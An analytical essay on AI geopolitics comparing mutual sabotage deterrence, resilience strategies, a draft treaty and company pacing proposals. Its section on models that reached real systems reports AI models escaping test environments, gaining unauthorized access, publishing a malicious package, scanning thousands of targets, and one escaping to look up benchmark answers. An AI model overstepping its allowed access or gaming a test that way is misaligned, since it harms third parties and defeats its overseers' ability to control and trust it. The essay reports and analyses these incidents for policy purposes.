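Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would begin by formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make this promise official doctrine, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he sees the promises as a base for further steps, such as working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

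Each side would also need to know much more about the other's AI. Mazarr expects this intelligence to become more important than reports on foreign armed forces. The agencies gathering it would also look for signs that someone had misused an AI or lost control of one, and work out who was behind an attack. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind, partly because a government that fears defeat may do something desperate.

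The main proposal is resilience. Some measures would protect the AI industry by hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending its facilities, and by building spare capacity. Others would prepare society as a whole through much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, practice at working while systems are down, and research on keeping AI under control. These measures would help against an engineered pathogen or a terrorist cyberattack, which threats of sabotage do little to prevent.

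All this depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, which was also Mazarr's reason for doubting a sudden strategic monopoly. He thinks far greater intelligence may not bring proportionally greater results in biology and strategic decision-making, because so many causes interact and chance plays such a large part. He also expects developers to need new kinds of model, and this variety should make progress even more uneven. If no country gains an advantage in everything at once, rivals have time to respond, and waiting is safer than attacking.

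Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He would rather make sure that a country attacked with the help of superintelligence could still retaliate in many ways.

Both camps can find support in the nuclear precedent, because the superpowers protected some things and exposed others. They hid their missile submarines but agreed in the ABM Treaty to leave most of their territory undefended. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a data centre like a city, whose exposure keeps its owner cautious. Mazarr treats it more like a submarine, which is a weaker comparison because a nuclear power could retaliate even if it had lost every data centre. But he is right about a more important difference, which is that destruction in the Cold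 War would have followed a nuclear attack, while under MAIM it would follow research, which a rival could easily misread.

### AGI Rideout

To "ride out" a nuclear attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the whole transition to AGI. They say an all-out race is dangerous for the United States because it is driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it.

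*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, lists five assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI relies on: the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly, rivals will not attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and the disruption at home will be manageable. Each may be plausible, but a policy that needs all of them is fragile. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

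Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would not disrupt progress much. They also want the country's defences to be resilient, with the ability to quickly develop countermeasures to whatever weapons a rival's AI made possible. According to the review, the measures include hardening, duplicating and dispersing facilities and protecting key staff. The plan would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot dangerous military uses of AI early and speed up the response.

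The reviewer thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves. They doubt that a state can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet they rely on an intelligence centre to notice dangerous applications in time. Treating the two differently seems reasonable for weapons that someone has to test and manufacture, such as a network of submarine-hunting sensors, but much less so for a cyberweapon, which might go unnoticed until its owner used it.

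In a 2025 chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explained why protection would not be enough by itself. An attacker can choose among chip factories, power lines, software and people, and will look for whichever is least protected. The defender also pays for most of its protection in advance. And deterrence by denial works poorly when attacks are cheap. Suppose wrecking a project is worth 100 to an attacker and a cyberattack costs it 2. The attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2%, and hardly any defence could guarantee keeping it below that. If the attacker also expects retaliation that does it 40 worth of damage, the chance has to be above 42%.

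That retaliation would probably have to go beyond the attacker's own AI industry. A country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its AI projects to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and whoever commits a small act of sabotage may expect not to be identified.

Mueller therefore adds reassurance and rewards. Attacking looks better to a government when the alternative is certain decline, as it did to Japan in 1941. Joint research, exchanges of technology or more openness about American projects could make peace look better to Beijing. He also notes that China may not want to attack. It might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use.

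### Could a country survive coming second?

Riding out the transition makes sense only if a country can survive a rival's lead. The political scientist James Fearon makes the best case that nuclear powers, at least, can, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan too complex to trust and impossible to rehearse. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and equipment not connected to any network. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could even keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

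Fearon thinks a perfect missile shield is even less likely. It would also not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear bombs or release underwater drones near a port. He concludes that a country with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power or force it to give up anything vital. The country with AGI might still take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them.

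This argument is strong because many of the countermeasures are simple. A country can keep a submarine in a lake without matching its rival's AI. But Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owner adapted, and that the adaptations could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, and that the greater risk would come in a crisis, when each side feared the other was about to strike. His argument is also less reassuring for the many countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't apply to an AI that has escaped human control and may not care about retaliation.

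Riding out a rival's lead in AGI is much more attractive if the lead is temporary, since the country that is behind only has to last until it catches up. A RAND report sets out two views on whether it could catch up. AGI could be like earlier technologies, where an early lead shrinks as rivals invest and imitate, or it could let the leader entrench itself permanently.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and argues that a resilient country could overtake the winner of the sprint. He writes that long-run success depends on the gain from AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose the leader's economy is 10% larger than the follower's, and AI adds 10% a year to it but accidents take away 5%. The follower gains 8% a year and loses 2%, so it grows by 6% a year against the leader's 5% and catches up after about ten years.

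The example also shows the argument's limits. Ten years is bearable if the leader can do little harm in the meantime. But in the tenfold recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the leader's advantage would grow much faster than these accidents could reduce it.

### The dispute over hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues would see much of this protection as provocative, since they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. The anonymous reviewer likewise warns that Beijing could take American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Mueller replies in effect that most protective measures pose little threat because they add little offensive power. That is true of a bunker, but it doesn't address the worry behind MAIM, which is that nobody could stop the work inside.

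In an invented example on the same scale as the earlier ones, the rival values stopping a dominance project at 100 and expects to lose 50 to retaliation. The builder values winning at 100 and holding back at 20, and would lose another 10 if sabotage succeeded.

| | Exposed project | Hardened project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 80% | 40% |
| Average value of an attack to the rival, before retaliation | 80 | 40 |
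| Does attacking pay? | Yes | No |
| Value of racing to the builder | 12 | 100 |

If the project is exposed, the builder expects an attack if it races, and it holds back because 12 is less than 20. If the project is hardened, the builder expects no attack and races. There is no attack in either case if both governments judge correctly. But if the builder is holding back and the rival wrongly believes it is racing, the rival attacks if the project is exposed but not if it is hardened.

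Leaving AI projects exposed to attack therefore restrains their builders but makes false alarms more dangerous, and hardening them does the reverse. Which is better depends on whether reckless projects or mistaken attacks are the greater danger. If preventive war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash think, the case for spending heavily to prevent one is weaker. But hardening would also help in a war that began for other reasons, such as the one in the Gulf.

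A government could avoid part of the dispute by protecting the country rather than its AI projects. Better hospitals, a sturdier power grid, safer submarines and better methods of identifying attackers would all help a country survive but do little to shield a training run. To reassure rivals, the government could leave its largest AI data centres exposed. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is so large, has so much spare capacity and belongs to several private companies. Extensive protection at home can also alarm a rival, such as the missile shield that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

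Loss of control is the harder problem for both RAND plans. If China recklessly sets AI to improving itself, the United States would, under Mazarr's plan, have promised not to stop it by force, and China may have hardened and dispersed the data centres anyway. The duplicate sites that protect a project from bombs could also give an escaped AI more places to run. Mazarr's programme includes alignment and control, and better intelligence might reveal the danger early, but neither gives an outsider a way to halt the project. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would have the United States prepare for the consequences rather than try to change the pace of progress.

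### If AI research accelerates

Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, however, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

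On that schedule, most of the physical resilience would come too late, because dispersing data centres and setting up new agencies takes years. Governments could still exchange pledges and improve their ability to identify attackers, but a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when a rival seemed about to pull ahead. Mazarr's advice to stay close in capability could also become dangerous. Once one country started a recursion, the other might have to start its own to keep up, and both would risk losing control of their AI.

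Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures would face a similar problem. If a rival's research ran at ten times the old pace, the rival would complete another decade's worth of research in the year a team took to counter one weapon. Having to manufacture weapons would slow the rival down, though not in cyberwarfare. Fearon's simple nuclear measures would probably hold up best.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would allow time to build most of what the RAND plans require. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, so a government that accepted those figures would still need a plan for the fast case.

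Mazarr's premise is about how suddenly advanced AI arrives, not how early. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research during 2026 fits his expectation of a gradual process with no single threshold. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that rivals will have time to adjust, because many small steps can still happen quickly.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project hopes will happen, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which leaves each side's compute vulnerable to attack. This vulnerability is easier to accept than under MAIM because each side can see much more of what the other is doing.

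Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes RAND's later "Freedom of Action" strategy, which would keep more options open by having the United States invest now in those it may need later. These include technology to verify agreements, information about who has how much computing power, and emergency plans. Such preparations could help stop a recursion by agreement, which resilience cannot do. Hardening fits this strategy less easily, because a government that later wanted mutual vulnerability would have to persuade its rival that it had no protected data centres left.

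## 2026: the dangers that deterrence leaves permitted

Even if MAIM worked exactly as its supporters hope, and no government started an intelligence recursion or had to sabotage one, companies could still build more capable AI every year, and armies and police forces could still buy it. Rivals would tolerate most of this because it would have little to do with the domination or uncontrolled recursion that MAIM assumes they fear.

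### The gap between rivals

The commenter who defended MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that the gap between rivals matters more than how capable either one's AI is. If so, two countries that were confident of staying level all the way to superintelligence would have less reason to sabotage each other. Delaney agrees that the gap matters more. He doubts that reaching superintelligence a week before China would make the United States supreme, and thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. His version of the case for MAIM is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to improve their AI slowly and safely together, while each can still sabotage the other.

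Two countries that advanced at the same pace might therefore never give each other a reason to attack, however dangerous their AI became. If both halved their safety testing, or both let AI systems decide whether missile warnings were real, neither would gain an advantage over the other.

Staying level gets harder as research speeds up because, as the commenter pointed out, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Suppose China is three months behind the United States and both countries' research speeds up tenfold. China is still three months behind, but that gap now amounts to 30 months of progress at the old pace. A government that was comfortable with the original gap might be frightened by the new one. This is why the commenter counted a recursion as a bid for dominance when other AI development might not be.

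The danger of losing control does not depend on who is ahead, and the commenter gave it as a separate reason for sabotage. If a country two years behind starts a recursion to catch up, the gap narrows at first, so a rival worried only about domination might tolerate the recursion for a while. A rival worried about losing control should object immediately.

If both countries started recursions in the same month, the gap between them might stay small while the danger of losing control grew. If each recursion had an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. Each government would have good reason to stop the other's project, but it could hardly demand that while continuing its own. Deterrence probably protects less against loss of control than against domination, because the risk of losing control is greatest when all the countries are racing, which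 leaves none of them in a position to object.

### What the rest of the plan covers

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They rely on nonproliferation and competitiveness to address several of the dangers that deterrence permits, but they offer no tool for others.

| Danger that deterrence leaves open | What else the plan offers |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted research short of full autonomy | Possibly earlier red lines, once states can verify them |
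| AI weapons that give nobody a decisive lead | No limit; competitiveness encourages them |
| Gradual erosion of human control | Competitiveness, including laws on AI agents |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Nonproliferation |
| Repression at home by a state that threatens no rival | Nothing specific |
| Harm to countries too weak to deter anyone | Nothing specific |

A red line at full autonomy permits a lab to have AI lead a quarter of its research, as Anthropic did by August 2026. Until states can verify earlier red lines, two rivals could both let AI take over nearly all their research without crossing this one. They would then be close to a recursion, and the threat of sabotage would have to deter them from taking the last step.

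AI weapons matter to MAIM when they give one side an overwhelming advantage. Two armies with equally good drone swarms could fight a terrible war without either having such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason for encouraging AI in drones and military command, since a country that refused it could lose to one that used it. But each army would still decide how much its officers should check before the AI acts, and an army that checks less can act faster. A rival is more likely to respond by reducing its own checks than by attacking a data centre to make the other side's officers more careful.

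Hendrycks and colleagues discuss surveillance, but their chart of dangers and tools omits repression. A government could use AI to track every dissident in the country without gaining any advantage over a foreign rival. MAIM might even protect such a government. Delaney defines China's near-total disempowerment as either the end of Communist Party rule or the loss of China's status as a great power, so a threat that prevents it also helps keep the party in office. One measure he considers would reassure repressive governments as much as any others: the United States would write into its models' specifications that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard.

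Wildeford and Delaney count this as a drawback of MAIM, because it would lock in the current balance of power and give up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. The drawback seems smaller to anyone who doubts that a dominant United States would use AI that way. Their argument also depends on the assumption that repression is a problem only in other countries. An American government that turned AI against its own citizens would be equally safe from foreign sabotage.

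Weak countries cannot make the threat. Peru has no means of disabling an American or Chinese AI project and could not survive a serious confrontation with either country. It would still benefit if China deterred a reckless American recursion, since a loss of control could harm everybody. A strong country may also protect a weak one for its own reasons, but Peru would have no say in which AI activities were deterred.

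During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly while they fought in, or armed, wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither wants a nuclear war, smaller conflicts can look safer to start. Similarly, a great power that used AI to disrupt a poor neighbour's elections or power grid might alarm its rivals, but probably not enough for them to risk a war over its data centres.

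### Criminals, states and open models

Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in TIME that MAIM was also designed to restrict the ambitions of "malicious actors". The chart in *Superintelligence Strategy* gives MAIM a narrower role and leaves terrorists to nonproliferation. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence, mostly about hacking, of how well states were keeping dangerous abilities from spreading.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining AI agents with software designed to test an organization's own defences. They used cheap, capable open models or bought access from illegal resellers. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, which reportedly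 played a part in a compromise of the European Commission in October.

Chip tracking does little to stop these attackers, and someone who buys access from an illegal reseller may also get around a developer's customer checks. The main remaining defense is the safeguards in the models, which are weakest in open models.

But most of the attacks were linked to states rather than to the terrorists Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarizes a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. The agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. The figures predate the autumn rise and include attacks made without AI, so they don't measure what AI added.

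The available tools do little to prevent small cyberattacks by states. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a British water company is not bidding for world dominance, so MAIM gives nobody a reason to respond. Nonproliferation doesn't help much either, since a major power can train its own hackers and models. Ordinary threats of retaliation have evidently not stopped such attacks, perhaps because each one is too small to justify a crisis.

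The evidence on whether AI favours attackers is mixed. On 3 November Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Officials pointed to the surge in software flaws that suppliers were finding, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise. This is compatible with the experts' observation, because the NCSC's report concerned already familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys. The agency said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now.

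Defenders were using AI too. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. These patches help only those who can install them. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences were not ready. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for every organization. On balance, this evidence supports Hendrycks and colleagues about the direction of the danger, but it does not cover mass-casualty terrorism or pathogens.

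### What Moonshot left out

Nonproliferation also depends on the companies that publish models. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the full weights to follow by 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

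| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

That may understate their effect on a long attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, each as hard as a typical task in the test, and the model gets one try at each. The whole attack would succeed about 61% of the time if the model's success rate per step were 90.5%, and about 35% of the time if it were 81%. That is a substantial reduction, but K3 would have succeeded less than 1% of the time, and real attackers can often try again.

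The cuts probably did so little because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Even if a developer leaves hacking out of the training material, a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was omitted. Anyone who has the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

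Moonshot did achieve its stated aim. Its model scored 81% on the test, no better than DeepSeek's, instead of the 90.5% that would have beaten it. But an attacker can use the DeepSeek model instead. One company's restraint therefore holds back the best freely available hacking model only until a less careful company publishes a better one.

A threat of sabotage seems unlikely to help here. K3.1 Pro was still worse at hacking than the best closed models, so it did not put China ahead, and publishing the weights lets every other country use them. Like theft, publication narrows the gap between rivals. An open release could therefore make the great powers feel safer from one another while giving terrorists and criminals a better tool, which brings deterrence into conflict with nonproliferation.

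Hendrycks may still be right that great powers share an interest in preventing this. But the public quarrel over Moonshot in 2026 was about how China was keeping up with the United States. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. That is a poor start for cooperation on which models either country's companies should publish.

### Models that reached real systems

During tests in 2026, several AI models got into outside computer systems that no one had intended them to enter. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that this disclosure led the company to review its own tests, and that it found Claude models had gained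 unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

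The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions, which the institute said caused no harm. In October it reported that, in replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. So at least in that case, mistaking a real target for a simulated one doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

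The problem also occurred outside the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, since people could still stop the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI with those faults can cause damage without wanting to escape or take power. The incidents still matter for a recursion because the companies most likely to attempt one are those whose tests went wrong, and they would rely on similar models with much less supervision.

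These incidents almost certainly would not have crossed a rival's red line. None was a recursion, widened the gap between countries or threatened a state's survival. A Chinese cyberattack on Anthropic in response would have done far more damage than the incidents did.

The plan's other tools don't fit the incidents very well either. Nonproliferation is meant for AI agents that a reckless or malicious person unleashes, but these models belonged to established companies, and the testers were looking for dangerous abilities in order to guard against them. Better isolation of tests and national rules about reporting accidents would have helped, but neither requires a threat from abroad.

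Even a red line that covered escapes would be hard to enforce, because the developers were slow to notice them. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant set, which staff later came across while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. It found no other cases as serious. A foreign intelligence agency would have none of these records unless it stole them, though it might hear from the organizations whose systems the models had entered.

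The greater danger for MAIM may be that a rival mistakes an accident for sabotage. Hugging Face is one of many AI organizations that a coding agent might come across. Suppose an American model broke into a Chinese AI lab during a badly isolated test and damaged a training run. To Beijing, this would look like the covert sabotage it expects under MAIM. Washington might honestly deny any involvement, and the company responsible might not discover the break-in for months.

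In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorized incident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. A promise to report escaped models would be less demanding than an agreement about which AI projects to forbid, but it would work only if companies detected accidents sooner than Anthropic detected the one in January.

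### The case for a short list

Supporters of MAIM can argue that its narrow scope is a merit. Threatening sabotage is dangerous, and a government that did so over surveillance, drones and careless testing would either be disbelieved or have to attack constantly. A short list of prohibited activities also leaves out most AI use, which has nothing to do with a recursion.

The threat of sabotage can push a determined builder towards safer methods, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, only if those methods remain permitted. In the earlier example, sabotage had to succeed about 73% of the time to deter a builder for whom winning was worth 100 and holding back was worth 20. If a longer list of prohibitions also covered AI-assisted research and most military AI, and so reduced the value of holding back to 5, sabotage would have to succeed about 86% of the time.

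A longer list would also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example, intelligence agencies wrongly flagged 5% of 980 harmless projects, or 49. If they had to check each project for three forbidden activities instead of one, with an independent 5% error rate for each, they would wrongly flag about 140. Some of the additional activities, such as cutting corners on safety tests, would probably be harder to detect than a recursion, so the real error rate could be higher.

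A short list should also be easier for rivals to accept. China is unlikely to negotiate over its domestic surveillance, and the United States is unlikely to give up AI weapons that China is also building. If talks about a recursion had to wait for agreement on these issues, they might never begin.

This defence is convincing for most of the omissions. Sabotage would be a terrible way to protect dissidents, and even a perfect standoff could not make officials think harder before relying on AI. Addressing these dangers requires laws, institutions and ordinary diplomacy whether or not MAIM works. The main risk is that governments treat a stable standoff as proof that they have dealt with AI, and neglect the dangers it leaves in place.

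This argument is much less convincing for AI-assisted research, which brings a lab steadily closer to a recursion. A government may accept a ban on recursions because it can keep preparing for one. If both sides keep preparing, they could follow the agreement for years and still be able to break it within days.

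## November 2025 to December 2026: treaty and pacing lists compared with deterrence

Rivals could rule out a breakout within days only if they also gave up the preparations for it. Four researchers at MIRI proposed this in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with an article-by-article commentary. David Abecassis had complained that April that MAIM lacked a good red line, and the draft sets one at chips and computing power, as he had wanted. In 2026 leading AI companies made their own proposals to slow AI development rather than stop it.

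### What the draft treaty forbids

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

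The limits on training count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or spend more than 10²³ on further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Training with more than 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
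- Smaller training runs need no permission.

The top limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models.

To make the limits enforceable, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them while inspectors checked that nobody was training a forbidden one. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be a poor way to break the limits.

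At the same efficiency, a larger cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the top limit in about 12 days, and one of 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The low limit gives some protection, because they expect a model just above it to be harmless. But in a year, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could perform about 30 times the permitted number of operations.

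The draft also restricts research, because better methods would soon make the limits on training out of date. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/81 as much. The coalition would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

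A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. But according to the commentary, a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

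Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting a project. The article on "Protective Actions" cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and states that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. Stopping an unfinished AI project would usually be classed as preventive rather than pre-emptive, and the traditional legal standard does not allow preventive action. States that signed the treaty would arguably have consented to such action, but a state that refused to sign would not have.

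The restrictions would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting them, including a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions.

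### Why the line comes so early

MAIM's clearest red line is a fully autonomous recursion. The draft treaty would stop developers long before that, mainly because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but the treaty limits computing power because inspectors can measure it before training.

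They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires far more intrusive inspections. A model that is good at AI research is a particular problem because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on chips.

That part of the draft is now out of date. In August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves, so Scher and colleagues would have let people keep running them. A year later, by Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore have to restrict what existing models work on, or ban running the best of them. Interviews with researchers would not help much if AI systems were doing the research.

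Scher and colleagues had warned that further progress in AI could undermine the agreement if governments delayed. They thought it would be technically sufficient if adopted immediately, but said the political will did not exist.

The early line would block some useful AI. Developers could keep selling the models they had, and the coalition could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, but nobody could train a better general-purpose model. If the treaty had taken effect in November 2025, Anthropic almost certainly could not have trained the model that its mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Any benefits such models might bring to medicine or energy would also be delayed, perhaps for decades.

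Under the treaty, the United States would also give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. A government could abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate chips in a few places, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny than the treaty does.

Whether the treaty is worth the delay depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who accepts that figure will find it hard to name a delay that would do more harm. Someone who expects developers to learn to control each model before building the next will think the treaty gives up decades of benefits unnecessarily. The pacing plans are based on roughly this second view.

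### The companies' plans to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and democratic governments to help set the pace. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

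In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

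A wait of two or three months between generations would slow fast recursive self-improvement far more than it would slow ordinary research. Suppose an AI could build a much stronger successor in a month. A company could then go through 12 generations in a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. If each generation took a year anyway, the wait would make it at most a quarter longer.

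Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His own plan could also erode the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and two or three full waits under his plan would take that long. This is presumably why he combines the law with export controls and talks with Beijing.

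Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that the rules would apply to all frontier AI companies. But an American law has little power over a Chinese lab, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass one. Terry describes a cold response to the proposal outside Anthropic. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, its prospects could improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January, though the White House might still resist.

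OpenAI's proposal would require less of governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

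In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal sets no fixed ceiling, but the draft treaty would also let development resume once certain conditions were met. The bigger difference is that Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to continue under the treaty, whereas a company that sets its own limits can also decide that it has satisfied them.

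The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. If states gave such a body real powers, it would come much closer to the treaty than anything the companies proposed in November.

### Limits based on perplexity

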